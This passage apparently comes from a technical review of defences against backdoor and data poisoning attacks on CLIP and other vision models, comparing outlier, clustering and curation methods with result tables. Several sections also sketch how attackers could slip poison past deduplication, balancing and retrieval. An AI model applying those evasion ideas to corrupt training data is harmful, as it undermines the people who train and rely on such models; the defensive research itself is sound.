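Huang and colleagues tested ten attacks, most of them aimed at making CLIP answer "banana", and compared SLOF with three existing defences:

- Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) suspects the images that a network fits most easily.
- Cognitive Distillation (CD) finds the smallest part of an image that leaves the network's output unchanged, and judges the image by the size of that part.
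- SafeCLIP was made for CLIP and sorts pairs into safe and risky ones early in training.

The table shows each detector's AUC with ResNet-50 as CLIP's image network. The last column gives the attack success rate before and after removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining. A dash means no result after filtering was reported.

| Attack | Poisoned share | ABL | CD | SafeCLIP | SLOF | Attack success |
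|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.01% | 0.279 | 0.972 | 0.834 | 0.999 | 100.0%, 0.0% |
| Small patch, correct captions | 0.07% | 0.635 | 0.487 | 0.469 | 0.971 | 95.0%, 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 0.617 | 0.983 | 0.464 | 0.996 | 78.7%, 9.6% |
| Slight warping | 0.1% | 0.561 | 0.992 | 0.858 | 0.999 | 83.8%, 0.5% |
| Blended cartoon | 0.1% | 0.601 | 0.996 | 0.570 | 0.999 | 75.9%, 0.6% |
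| Repeating pattern | 0.1% | 0.569 | 0.991 | 0.822 | 0.997 | 67.3%, 0.2% |
| Generated pattern | 0.1% | 0.589 | 0.976 | 0.843 | 0.999 | 98.3%, – |
| Three triggers, one target | 0.1% | 0.473 | 0.993 | 0.810 | 0.997 | 79.5%, 0.6% |
| Three triggers, several targets | 0.1% | 0.532 | 0.953 | 0.781 | 0.987 | 74.7%, 15.0% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.817 | 1.000 | 100.0%, 0.0% |

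Huang and colleagues conclude that filters developed for labelled data fail on CLIP, but their results support this more for ABL than for CD. ABL failed, perhaps because a pair's loss in CLIP depends on the other pairs in its batch. CD scored above 0.95 on nine of the ten attacks, though only after they reversed its rule. Ordinary classifiers need a smaller part of a poisoned image than of a clean one to produce the same output, but CLIP needed a larger part. The comparison did not include filters that work class by class, such as Activation Clustering.

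Local outlier detection had a clearer advantage when the image network was a vision transformer (ViT). CD's AUC ranged from 0.084 to 0.964, and SLOF's from 0.715 to 0.985. The plain k-distance beat SLOF on several attacks, including the blended cartoon (0.997 against 0.884), so the best detector depends on the network. Detection worked better with ResNet-50, so Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the data with ResNet-50 before training whatever network the owner wants.

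SLOF also performed well on other scraped datasets, but less uniformly. On CC12M, which has about 12 million image–text pairs, its AUC was at least 0.99 for most attacks and 0.897 for the patch with correct captions. On RedCaps, which contains captioned images from Reddit, the ordinary patch was harder to detect than on CC3M, with an AUC of 0.937.

Scoring all of CC3M took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for ABL and 11.2 hours for CD. The 15-minute run used one GPU-hour, excluding the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the CLIP model that supplies the embeddings. Getting a clean model then requires training again on the remaining pairs, so cleaning roughly doubles the compute used for training. The choice of detector has little effect on the total unless the detector is as slow as CD.

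### One poisoned pair in ten thousand

A filter with an AUC near 1 can still remove almost entirely clean pairs. Suppose a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 300 poisoned ones, and a filter removes all 300 along with 1% of the clean pairs. That 1% is about 30,000 pairs, so only one removed pair in 101 is poisoned. For half of the removed pairs to be poisoned, the filter would have to remove only about 0.01% of the clean pairs.

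PatchSearch avoided this problem in its tests because 0.5% to 1% of the images were poisoned. The problem remains even in SLOF's best results. With the small patch, a threshold that caught 95% of the poison also removed 0.25% of the clean pairs. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, that means removing 285 poisoned pairs and about 7,500 clean ones. For the patch with correct captions, catching 95% of the poison meant removing 11.2% of the clean pairs, or more than 330,000.

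Removing 95% of the poisoned pairs may not be enough either. That would leave 15 of the 300, and Carlini and Terzis needed only three to change the classification of a single picture 40% of the time. To be safe, an owner has to set a low threshold and lose many more clean pairs.

Huang and colleagues removed 10% of CC3M. When 0.01% of the pairs were poisoned, at least 999 of every 1,000 removed pairs must have been clean. Yet CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than one percentage point in any test, and sometimes rose. Removing 1% was enough against the small patch, and they judge that 5% would be enough for the other triggers. When they trained simple classifiers on the embeddings for seven datasets, average accuracy usually fell by less than one point, but in one case by 3.1 points.

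These averages could hide the loss of rare subjects, as with the young gulls. An image of an unusual orchid is likely to have a sparse neighbourhood in a random batch, because the batch is unlikely to contain another.

Filtering makes human inspection more realistic. At five seconds a pair, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to look at 3 million pairs, but about 42 hours for the 30,300 in the example. The inspector might still miss a faint pattern in a correctly captioned image of a banana.

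### The birthday cake in CC3M

Huang and colleagues applied their detector to CC3M without adding any poison and checked the top-ranked images by eye. Some were "image no longer available" placeholders that websites had substituted for the original pictures, but the dataset still paired them with the old captions. Such pairs are useless for training, which helps explain why the filter could remove so many "clean" pairs with little harm.

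They also found 798 similar pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. That is about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the share that was enough for a deliberate backdoor. A batch of 2,048 would contain 0.7 of them on average, so they too could appear isolated.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the cake worked as a trigger by adjusting one of the pictures until pasting it onto other images moved those images' embeddings towards the cake caption. With the adjusted picture pasted on, their own CLIP model matched 92.4% of ImageNet test images to that caption. A similarly optimised pattern succeeded 98.9% of the time on a publicly released model from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. That model was trained on CC12M, the larger successor to CC3M.

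An optimised pattern can sometimes control a network that contains no backdoor, so the researchers ran the same procedure with great white sharks as the target. Two attempts produced patterns that worked only 45.4% and 13.1% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the cake, because the search for a shark pattern started from random values instead of a real picture, but the gap is large enough to make an accidental backdoor plausible. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the cakes, and they resemble the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained classifiers.

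### Attackers who know the detector

Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the outlier score and tries to reduce it. They gave this attacker control of training and added the poisoned images' SLOF score to the training loss. The small patch still worked on every test image, but detection improved slightly, from an AUC of 0.999 to 1.000. They argue that the attacker can make a poisoned image look normal only among particular neighbours, while the detector draws new batches with different ones.

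This attacker has more control than one who only publishes images, but the test covers only one trigger and one way of evading the score. It doesn't cover attackers who design the images themselves to blend in, as Qi and colleagues did when they defeated SPECTRE.

It looks impractical for an attacker to evade SLOF by publishing so many poisoned images that they become one another's neighbours, since SLOF still worked when 5% of the pairs were poisoned, which is 150,000 images in a dataset of 3 million pairs. The attack would be more likely to work if the dataset's owner ran the detector on one concept at a time, because an attacker who has bought expired domains may supply most of the images for a rare concept. Sampling protects against this only if the owner draws batches from the whole dataset.

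### Agreement between image and caption

Checking captions against images can reveal poisoned pairs without using clusters or neighbours, since a poisoned caption often describes something that isn't in the picture. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) used this check against an attack on image search. They fine-tuned a pre-trained CLIP model on a set of captioned photographs in which 125 pairs (0.08%) combined captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. In searches for sheep after this attack, the highest-placed aeroplane had an average rank of about 2, compared with 51 in their baseline.

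Yang and colleagues' filter uses a separate pretrained CLIP model to embed each image and its caption, and removes pairs whose cosine distance is too large. The distances were around 0.75 for clean pairs and 0.85 for poisoned ones. The owner can choose a threshold by labelling a random sample by hand, and they set theirs at 0.80. After filtering and fine-tuning, the average rank of the best-placed aeroplane was 49, close to the baseline. Ordinary searches worked almost as well as before.

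The image–text agreement test depends on a model that has not learned from the same poison. A CLIP model trained on 300 patched pictures captioned "banana" learns to associate the patch with bananas, so it may well judge those pairs a good match. The outlier detector doesn't need a separate model, because it uses one trained on the suspect data. An owner who fine-tunes can use an earlier model for the agreement test, as Yang and colleagues did. An owner who trains from scratch needs a model from somebody else, whose training data may also have come from the web.

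Even with a trustworthy model, the test can't catch poisoned images with correct captions. A patched photograph of a banana still matches a caption about bananas, and SLOF with ResNet-50 also performed worst on this attack. Nightshade's altered photographs, also correctly captioned, often passed such a filter.

The two tests would probably also treat CC3M's accidental faults differently. A placeholder doesn't match the caption of the picture it replaced, so an agreement filter should remove it. The filter would keep the 798 birthday cakes, because their caption describes them accurately.

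## Clustering in the curation of billion-image datasets, 2022–2026

The largest runs of k-means on scraped images are used to remove repeated pictures and balance the subjects, which dataset builders call curation. Some pictures appear on the web thousands of times, and common subjects vastly outnumber rare ones, so much of the training on an uncurated dataset goes to things the network has already learned. Curation is not intended to find poison or wrong labels, but it still changes how much poison reaches the network.

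### SemDeDup

Comparing files exactly finds only exact copies. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, look for what they call semantic duplicates, which are versions of one picture with different margins, proportions or colours. Online shops produce many of these when each restyles the same product photograph. Embeddings can reveal such pairs, but comparing every image with every other in LAION-440M, a filtered set of 440 million image–text pairs, would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons. SemDeDup uses k-means to avoid most of them:

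1. Embed every image with a pretrained CLIP model.
2. Run k-means with 50,000 clusters.
3. Within each cluster, compute the cosine similarity of every pair, and treat pairs with a similarity of at least 1 − ε as duplicates.
4. From each group of duplicates, keep the image least similar to the cluster's centre and delete the rest.

This takes about 4.6 × 10¹² comparisons, some 40,000 times fewer. SemDeDup uses k-means only to narrow the search, so it relies on just the first of the four assumptions behind a clustering filter, that similar images have nearby embeddings. If two copies fall in different clusters, both stay in the dataset, which does little harm. Increasing the number of clusters from 10,000 to 70,000 raised the trained model's ImageNet accuracy only from 66.6% to 67.1%.

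With ε = 0.03, half the images in LAION-440M had at least one duplicate. One cluster contained about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Deleting 37% of the dataset did not reduce CLIP's ImageNet accuracy. Deleting half reduced it by 0.5 points and halved the training time, while average accuracy over 24 datasets rose from 54.1% to 54.6%. The deduplication took 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training on the full dataset.

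Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues point out that SemDeDup does not address bad or misleading data. It does remove one kind of bad data by accident, since those 318,000 icons all had captions describing something else. Developers have also applied the method to video, and *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports that it removed about 30% of the training clips.

### Density-based pruning

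Even without duplicates, a dataset may contain a million ordinary photographs of golden retrievers in parks. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (Abbas, Rusak and colleagues, 2024) reduces this redundancy by deleting the images nearest each cluster's centre, an idea taken from a 2022 method by Sorscher and colleagues. This density-based pruning assumes that a model has the least left to learn from those images. CurriculumNet did the opposite, because it treated images near the centre of a class as the most likely to have correct labels.

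A rule that favours images far from the centre will also favour mistakes, so two other steps come first. SemDeDup removes duplicates, which otherwise dominate the clusters and make distance from the centre meaningless. A CLIP model then removes pairs whose image and caption don't match. For the pruning itself, k-means divides the remaining images into 500 clusters, and each cluster j receives a complexity

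Cⱼ = d_inter × d_intra

where d_inter is the average distance from the cluster's centre to the 20 nearest other centres, and d_intra is the average distance from its members to its own centre. The share of the final dataset that comes from cluster j is

Pⱼ = exp(Cⱼ/0.1) / Σᵢ exp(Cᵢ/0.1)

Suppose a tight cluster with close neighbours has d_inter = 0.2 and d_intra = 0.3, and a loose, isolated one has d_inter = 0.5 and d_intra = 0.6. Their complexities are 0.06 and 0.30, so the second supplies 11 times as many images as the first, whatever their original sizes. If a cluster has too few images to fill its share, the program finds the closest distribution that the data allow.

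Abbas, Rusak and colleagues reduced LAION-440M to 277 million images by deduplication and then to 112 million by pruning. A CLIP model trained on the pruned set outperformed one trained on unpruned LAION, with about 28% of the computation. The gain on ImageNet was 1.1 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 2.5 according to its results section. Choosing each cluster's share by its complexity raised average accuracy on 38 datasets by about one point over Sorscher's fixed rule.

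In the DataComp Medium benchmark, every team filters the same 128 million raw image-caption pairs. Density-based pruning did slightly better there on ImageNet than the previous best method, T-MARS, which uses no clusters. T-MARS hides any text in an image before checking whether the image matches its caption. But over all 38 tests, density-based pruning averaged at most 35.4%, compared with 36.1% for T-MARS.

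### Hierarchical k-means and balanced sampling

VentureBeat's *Meta and Google researchers' new data curation method could transform self-supervised learning* explains that k-means gives common subjects more clusters, so taking the same number of images from each cluster does not balance a dataset. If dogs fill 300 clusters and orchids fill one, the sample will contain 300 times as many dogs as orchids.

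Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, apply k-means repeatedly, first to the images and then to the cluster centres from each previous run. If millions of dog images form 300 clusters in the first run, they count as only 300 points in the second and attract fewer of the new centres. Each further level reduces their share again. Within a level, the method also resamples points from the clusters and repeats the clustering, to keep dense regions from dominating. *Understanding Ice Crystal Habit Diversity with Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) gives a small example in which 3.2 million images are grouped into 50,000 clusters, then 5,000, 1,000 and finally 200.

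Sampling starts at the top. The program divides the target number of images among the coarsest clusters, divides each cluster's quota among the clusters inside it, and continues down to single images. Small clusters can't always fill an equal quota. *MarineSet* (2026), which applies the method to underwater sound recordings, therefore looks for the whole number n that minimises

|N − Σⱼ min(n, sⱼ)|

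where N is the target and sⱼ is the size of cluster j. To draw 150 images from clusters of 1,000, 100 and 10, the answer is n = 70, which takes 70, 70 and 10. The smallest cluster's share rises from 0.9% to 6.7%, still far from a third.

This shortage can prevent the method from balancing the data. *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology* (Chen et al., 2025) tried the method on microscope images of tissue. The smallest top-level clusters ran out whenever more than 1% of the data was kept, so every larger selection remained considerably unbalanced. The paper examined two levels of clusters, and balancing one left the other almost as unbalanced as possible, because the densest coarse clusters contained more of the finer ones.

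Vo and colleagues tested their method on web images, satellite images and text. Networks trained on the curated data outperformed those trained on the raw data, and matched or outperformed those trained on manually selected collections. The web images came from a pool of 743 million, according to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Balancing Web Data Distributions*.

### Retrieval from trusted images

Another way to curate a pool is to search it for images similar to ones that have already been checked. *DINOv2* (2023), a self-supervised model from Meta, was trained on 142 million images chosen from 1.2 billion on the web. Meta removed near-duplicates, embedded the remaining images, and searched for those close to images in trusted collections such as ImageNet and Google Landmarks. For large collections, it took the nearest neighbours of each trusted image. For small ones, it first divided the pool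 into clusters with k-means, then sampled images from each trusted image's cluster. The whole process took less than two days on 160 graphics processors.

Retrieval avoids having to decide which clusters are bad, because the trusted seed images show which ones are wanted. But it depends more heavily on the embeddings, which must place pictures close together only when they are similar in the ways that matter. The seeds must also cover everything the network should learn. If no seed shows anything like an orchid, retrieval drops orchids along with unwanted logos. *Automated data curation for self-supervised learning in underwater acoustic analysis* (2025) objects that this supposedly self-supervised method still needs a large labelled dataset to match against.

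### DINOv3 and later datasets

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches on a much larger scale. Its pool was about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, which the platform had already moderated. Five levels of k-means, with 200 million clusters at the bottom and 25,000 at the top, produced a balanced selection of 1.689 billion images, about a tenth of the pool. The dataset also included images retrieved from the pool using seed datasets, and several public datasets in full.

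To measure the benefit, they trained a model on each kind of data for 200,000 steps, a fifth as long as the first stage of DINOv3's training. The first two rows of the table test recognition of ImageNet's classes, first by comparing embeddings directly and then by training a simple classifier on them. ObjectNet tests recognition of everyday objects in unusual positions, iNaturalist tests recognition of species, and Paris tests whether the model can find other photographs of the same landmark.

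| Test | Raw pool | Clustering | Retrieval | Full mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, nearest neighbours | 80.1 | 79.4 | 84.0 | 84.6 |
| ImageNet, classifier | 84.8 | 85.4 | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| ObjectNet | 70.3 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 72.8 |
| iNaturalist | 70.1 | 81.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |
| Paris | 63.3 | 85.2 | 82.7 | 85.9 |

Clustering barely changed the ImageNet results, lowering one of them, but it added 11 points on species and 22 on landmarks. The species and landmark tests require telling apart many uncommon things, so a more even selection should help. Retrieval beat clustering on ImageNet and species, though this comparison favours retrieval if the seeds resemble the test images. The mixture was best on every test. In the full training run, it included ImageNet's own training images in a tenth of all batches, so its lead on ImageNet is probably not due to curation alone.

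OpenLVD200M, an open dataset built the same way, followed within months. *SigLino* (2025) describes how four levels of clustering, run on 12 computing nodes, selected a balanced set of 200 million images from a pool of 2.3 billion. The pool combines LAION with another web dataset, DFN.

In 2026, *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* cast some doubt on the need for balancing. Its model, LingBot-Vision, trained on 161 million images, about five-sixths of which were retrieved from a pool of 2 billion, with no clustering to balance the subjects. It still matched or outperformed the DINO models on tasks such as estimating depth at every point in an image. Its developers attribute this to their training objective, not their data. But they changed both together, and the tasks where LingBot-Vision did well are not the recognition tests on which balancing helped DINOv3 most.

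### Rare subjects

Noise filters tend to delete unusual correct images, while balancing can keep them and remove common ones. Of the 1,000 gulls, 20 are young birds. If the young birds form their own cluster and the program draws up to 100 images per cluster, it keeps all 20 and discards most of the adults. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026) describes the method as in effect upsampling rare concepts, although it doesn't copy images and so doesn't increase the number of pictures of a rare subject.

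The benefit depends on how finely the program divides the pool. Density-based pruning used 500 clusters for 277 million images, or more than half a million images per cluster, which is far too coarse for an orchid species to have its own. Orchid images would be kept only if they lay far from the centre of a cluster of flowers. DINOv3's 200 million clusters hold an average of 85 images each, so a species could easily fill one.

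The algorithm cannot distinguish a rare subject, such as orchids, from a rare fault, such as badly scanned receipts, so it raises the share of small clusters of either kind.

Deduplication with too loose a threshold can remove distinct images of rare subjects, since it may treat photographs of similar species as duplicates. *CuraWeb* (2026) addresses the same problem in web text. A fixed threshold deleted too many technical documents, so *CuraWeb* replaced it with a weighted vote for borderline cases.

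There is also no single correct balance. *Concept-Aware Batch Sampling Improves Language-Image Pretraining* (Ghosh, 2026) finds that test sets for classification and image search differ in how many concepts a picture contains. It proposes leaving the dataset unchanged and choosing the images for each training batch to suit the task. Versions of this method designed for classification and for search both outperformed random batches.

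### Effects on poison

An invented dataset can illustrate how balancing affects poison. Suppose a pool of 1 million images forms 1,000 clusters, most with about 1,000 images, and the program draws up to 100 images from each. The table shows what happens to different sets of planted images, assuming for simplicity that the clean images contain no duplicates.

| Planted images | Share of the pool | After drawing 100 per cluster | After deduplicating, then drawing |
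|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied, in their own cluster | 0.01% | 100 left, 0.1% | 100 left, 0.1% |
| 100 near-identical, in their own cluster | 0.01% | 100 left, 0.1% | 1 left, 0.001% |
| 100 varied, among 900 clean images | 0.01% | about 10 left, 0.01% | about 10 left, 0.01% |
| 5,000 varied, in their own cluster | 0.5% | 100 left, 0.1% | 100 left, 0.1% |

In the first row, balancing makes the poison ten times as common, because its cluster is a tenth of the usual size and loses no images. A random sample of the same size would have kept only about 10 of the 100 planted images. The number of poisoned images kept may matter more than their share of the dataset, since Carlini and Terzis found that the strength of a backdoor in CLIP depended mainly on the number of poisoned pairs.

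The last row shows that a quota also limits large groups. An attacker could get around this limit by planting 50 different kinds of picture instead of one. If each kind formed its own cluster of 100, all 5,000 images would be kept and make up 5% of the selection.

Real pipelines would usually amplify the poison less. DINOv3's selection takes about 8 images from an average bottom-level cluster of 85, so a planted group of 85 images in an ordinary part of the hierarchy would shrink about as much as everything else. Its share of the dataset would grow only in a sparsely filled branch, where quotas are large relative to the number of images available.

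Poisoned images with a small trigger may not form their own cluster. Curators generally embed images with a network trained on other data, whereas Activation Clustering uses the network trained on the poisoned data. A network trained on other data will place a dog with a small sticker near other dogs, so the poisoned images will be spread over as many clusters as they have subjects. Their share should then stay roughly the same, as in the third row.

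The effect of density-based pruning is harder to predict. Planted images that form a tight cluster would have low complexity, so pruning would delete most of them. But Huang and colleagues found that backdoor images have sparse neighbourhoods in CLIP embeddings, and density-based pruning is designed to keep images in sparse regions. Their embeddings came from a model trained on the poisoned data, so the same pattern may not appear in a curator's embeddings.

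SemDeDup's rule for choosing which copy to keep could also help an attacker. Suppose 1,000 websites show the same photograph of a vase, and an attacker publishes one more copy with a small patch in the corner. If all 1,001 count as duplicates, the program keeps the one least similar to the cluster's centre, which may well be the altered copy, and removes all the genuine ones. Choosing at random would reduce the chance of keeping the altered copy to one in 1,001. It should not make the trained model less accurate, because Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues measured 66.90% accuracy on ImageNet with either rule.

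Retrieval should remove planted images that don't resemble any seed image, but it may concentrate those that do. DINOv2 kept 142 million of 1.2 billion images, so if every planted image passed the selection, their share of the dataset would rise about eightfold. An attacker could try to achieve this by planting slightly altered copies of seed images, since the ImageNet seeds are public and such a copy is likely to be among its seed's nearest neighbours. A correctly labelled image with a faint trigger might also be close enough to a seed to be retrieved.

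All of this is inferred from how the methods work. A limited search found no study that measures how much poison survives deduplication, pruning, balancing or retrieval in training data. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) notes that research on poisoning self-supervised models offers limited insight into how poison changes the structure of clusters.

Experiments in two related settings suggest that deduplication can counter planted images that repeat. *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025) attacks a collection of images and texts that an AI model consults when it answers questions. Deleting files with identical hashes weakened the attack when it repeated one image, but had no effect when it used varied, newly generated images. *EnTruth* (2024) considers dataset owners who plant repeated images to recognise models trained on their data without permission. A standard similarity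 threshold was enough to find and remove all the repeats.

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, warn that the pipelines behind LAION, DataComp and DINOv2 rely on images from unvetted sources. They propose checking a curated dataset with a separate detector before training. To build one, they altered photographs so that a standard classifier's accuracy on ten classes fell from 100% to 9.2%. They then embedded the altered and original versions with a pretrained model and trained a simple classifier to tell them apart. Trained on 100 images, this detector classified the other 900 correctly.

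The experiment tests the detector but not the curation, because the altered images did not have to pass deduplication or sampling. They were also designed to fool a classifier that was already trained rather than to plant a backdoor in a new one. The detector is trained on labelled examples of the attack, which the owner of a scraped dataset doesn't normally have.

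## Checking clusters against other evidence, 2021–2026

The size, shape and position of a cluster do not show why its images are alike. K-means splits clean classes as well as poisoned ones, and the attacks by Qi and colleagues leave no separate cluster. From 2021, researchers also used other information, such as how groups of images affect one another during training, or which images a person has confirmed as clean or poisoned.

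### Groups that do not help one another in training

Training on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes helps a network recognise other aeroplanes, but it doesn't teach the network to call an aeroplane with a small patch a bird. Pictures that teach this don't help with ordinary aeroplanes either. Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021), in *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, use this difference to separate poisoned images from clean ones. For two sets of images, S and T, they define

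ε(S | T; α) = the average error on S of networks trained on random samples of S and T combined

Each sample contains a share α of every class, typically a quarter or a half, because a network trained on all the images could memorise them. A set of images T is incompatible with a set S if adding T to the pool does not reduce the error on S. Suppose networks trained on random halves of a clean set misclassify 10% of that set. If adding some poisoned images to the pool raises the error on the clean set to 12%, those images are incompatible with the clean ones.

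Jin and colleagues prove that this measure can separate a mixture of two sets if every part of one is incompatible with every part of the other. Of all the subsets with the lowest possible error, the smallest then comes entirely from one set. Nobody can test every subset, so they use an approximation, inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), followed by a vote:

1. Train a network on a random share α of the current set, which at first is the whole dataset.
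2. Compute the network's loss on every training image and average it with the losses from earlier rounds.
3. Make the images with the lowest losses the new current set, and repeat with a smaller set each time.
4. When the set reaches its final size, put it aside and start again with the remaining images.
5. Train one network on each of the resulting subsets. A network votes for another subset if it classifies more than half of that subset correctly, and its vote counts in proportion to the number of images it trained on.
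6. Keep the subsets that receive more than half of the possible votes.

The vote replaces the rule that the smaller cluster is the bad one. It still requires most images to be clean, but across the whole dataset rather than within each class, so an attacker can't defeat it just by supplying most of the images in a small class.

Jin and colleagues tested 165 combinations of attack, classes and trigger, and counted a defence as successful if the trigger worked less than 1% of the time afterwards. The columns in the table give the number of poisoned images as a percentage of one class, except in the third row, where the percentage applies to every class.

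| Dataset and attack | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small patch on one class | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch on all other classes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch, each class relabelled as another | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| CIFAR-10, small picture such as a peace sign | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
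| Traffic signs, small patch | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Traffic signs, small picture | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The next best filter, one of three older methods that included Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, succeeded in only five of the 24 tests in the first row. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on traffic signs.

This method stopped 50 of 55 attacks when 5% of the images were poisoned but only 36 of 55 at 20%, whereas k-means detects poison more easily when there is more of it. With more poison in every random sample, the networks probably learn the trigger quickly, so poisoned images get low losses and end up in the same subsets as clean ones.

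The method stopped 41 of 45 clean-label attacks, although such attacks should be difficult for it because, as Khaddaj and colleagues objected, a correctly labelled image of a cat with a trigger can still help a network recognise cats. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy on the poisoned class rose as they added such images. But the attack had altered the images to resemble other classes, and accuracy on those classes fell enough to lower overall accuracy. The poison therefore remained incompatible with the clean data as a whole.

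The method did worse in two of the clean-label settings that Khaddaj and colleagues tested later, where it weakened the attacks but did not stop them. If an attacker's images help their own class without harming the others, there is no incompatibility for the method to detect.

### Labels that disagree with their cluster

A network trained without labels can't learn to associate a trigger with the attacker's label. Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, used this to filter recordings of spoken commands. They embedded the recordings with DINO, a self-supervised method that also exists for images and preceded DINOv2. DINO trains a "student" network to match a "teacher" network's output for a differently altered version of the same recording. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

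After training DINO on the poisoned recordings, the program runs k-means with 1,000 clusters on all classes together. It keeps only the recordings that carry the most common label in their cluster. A refined version then finds the directions that best separate the remaining labels and clusters all the recordings again along them.

The main test used 85,511 one-second recordings in 12 classes, with 63% of the recordings in a class of miscellaneous words. Thebaud and colleagues added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings from that class and relabelled them "left".

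| Filter | Poison removed | Clean recordings removed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 4.2% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Spectral Signatures | 70.3% | 43.3% | 99.5% |
| DINO and k-means | 99.6% | 7.4% | 1.7% |
| The same, clustered twice | 99.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Clustered twice, removing from one class only | 99.7% | 0.3% | 5.2% |

The dataset had only 3,577 genuine recordings of "left", so about 60% of that class was poison. This probably helps explain why Activation Clustering failed, since it deletes the smaller part of a class. The DINO filter doesn't need a clean majority in the class. If one of the miscellaneous words is "dog", a recording of "dog" with a quiet clap still sounds like the other recordings of "dog", and about nine in ten of those have their original label, so the poisoned recording is in the minority.

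The filter in the last row of the table removes recordings only from the class with the most suspects, on the assumption that the attacker chose a single class. It kept most of the clean recordings. But when the attacker poisoned only about 300 recordings of "no", the filter picked the wrong class and kept all the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time.

When the clap was played at 50% volume instead of 10%, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time. The louder clap probably dominated the embeddings, so the poisoned recordings formed their own clusters, where the filter treated "left" as correct because it was the most common label. Older filters are designed to find this kind of cluster, so combining them with the DINO filter might work at both volumes.

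None of the steps depends on sound, so the same procedure could work on photographs, although this experiment doesn't show how well. Deep k-NN already checks image labels in a similar way, by comparing each label with those of the image's nearest neighbours. On scraped images, the DINO filter should also remove ordinary in-distribution noise, such as tower cranes labelled "crane bird". It can't catch clean-label poison, because the poisoned images' labels agree with their clusters.

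### Rules for keeping a class whole

Filters that split every class in two need a way to avoid deleting half of a clean one. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, propose such a rule for continual learning, where a network learns from a series of datasets and can't return to earlier ones. They embed the images with a frozen network trained on ImageNet, divide each class with k-means, and decide as follows:

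1. Treat any image as suspect if its label is not among the classes allowed in the current dataset.
2. Keep a class whole if it has fewer than ten images or if k-means fails to produce two groups.
3. Also keep it whole if the smaller group holds more than 35% of the class and the class has no more than 1.5 times the median number of images.
4. Otherwise, treat the more compact group as suspect and keep the more spread-out one.

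The third rule protects classes that divide naturally, such as a bird class with flying and standing birds, but only if the split is fairly even. Two of the clean digit classes that Chen and colleagues tested in 2018 split 70/30, so this rule would not have protected them.

The size limit helps if an attacker adds images. If an attacker adds 1,100 images to a class of 1,000 and the other classes also have 1,000, the split is almost even but the class is too large to keep whole. An attacker who replaces images through expired domains doesn't make the class larger. If 500 of the 1,000 images are replaced, the split is even and the class is within the size limit, so the filter keeps all 1,000.

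After training a classifier on the accepted images, the method uses it to predict a label for each suspect image. It then compares the change the image would make to the classifier's weights with the change a typical image of the predicted class would make. If the two changes are similar enough, the method returns the image to the training data with its new label.

Lin and colleagues tested three label-changing attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They divided each dataset into 5 to 20 parts and poisoned 5% of every part. With the defence, the attack success rate was between 0.07% and 1.2%, and accuracy was at most 2.3 points lower than with clean data. Each of these figures comes from a single run. In a separate test with three runs on CIFAR-100, the attack success rate was 27.5% without the defence and 0.1% with it.

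Clustering may have contributed less to these results than it appears. In one diagnostic test, the attacker's target class belonged to the first of five parts of the data. If the main tests used a similar arrangement, most poisoned images had labels that were not allowed in their part, so the filter could reject them without clustering. Scraped datasets usually arrive with all their classes together, so checking labels this way would not work on them.

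Treating the compact group as suspect also depends on the trigger making poisoned images cluster tightly. If a frozen network was not trained on images with the trigger, the trigger may not affect its features, and poisoned images taken from nine different classes could then be more spread out than the clean ones.

The experiments also leave unclear how well the rules avoid removing clean images unnecessarily. With the clustering filter alone, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 55.7%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the loss of clean images. Adding an initial round of training on the accepted images raised accuracy to 61.8%, and relabelling suspect images raised it further to 90.7%. Yet in the test with three runs, leaving out the relabelling made no noticeable difference (91.4% against 91.2%). These tests measured accuracy and attack success but did not count the clean images removed.

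### Poison in the reference set

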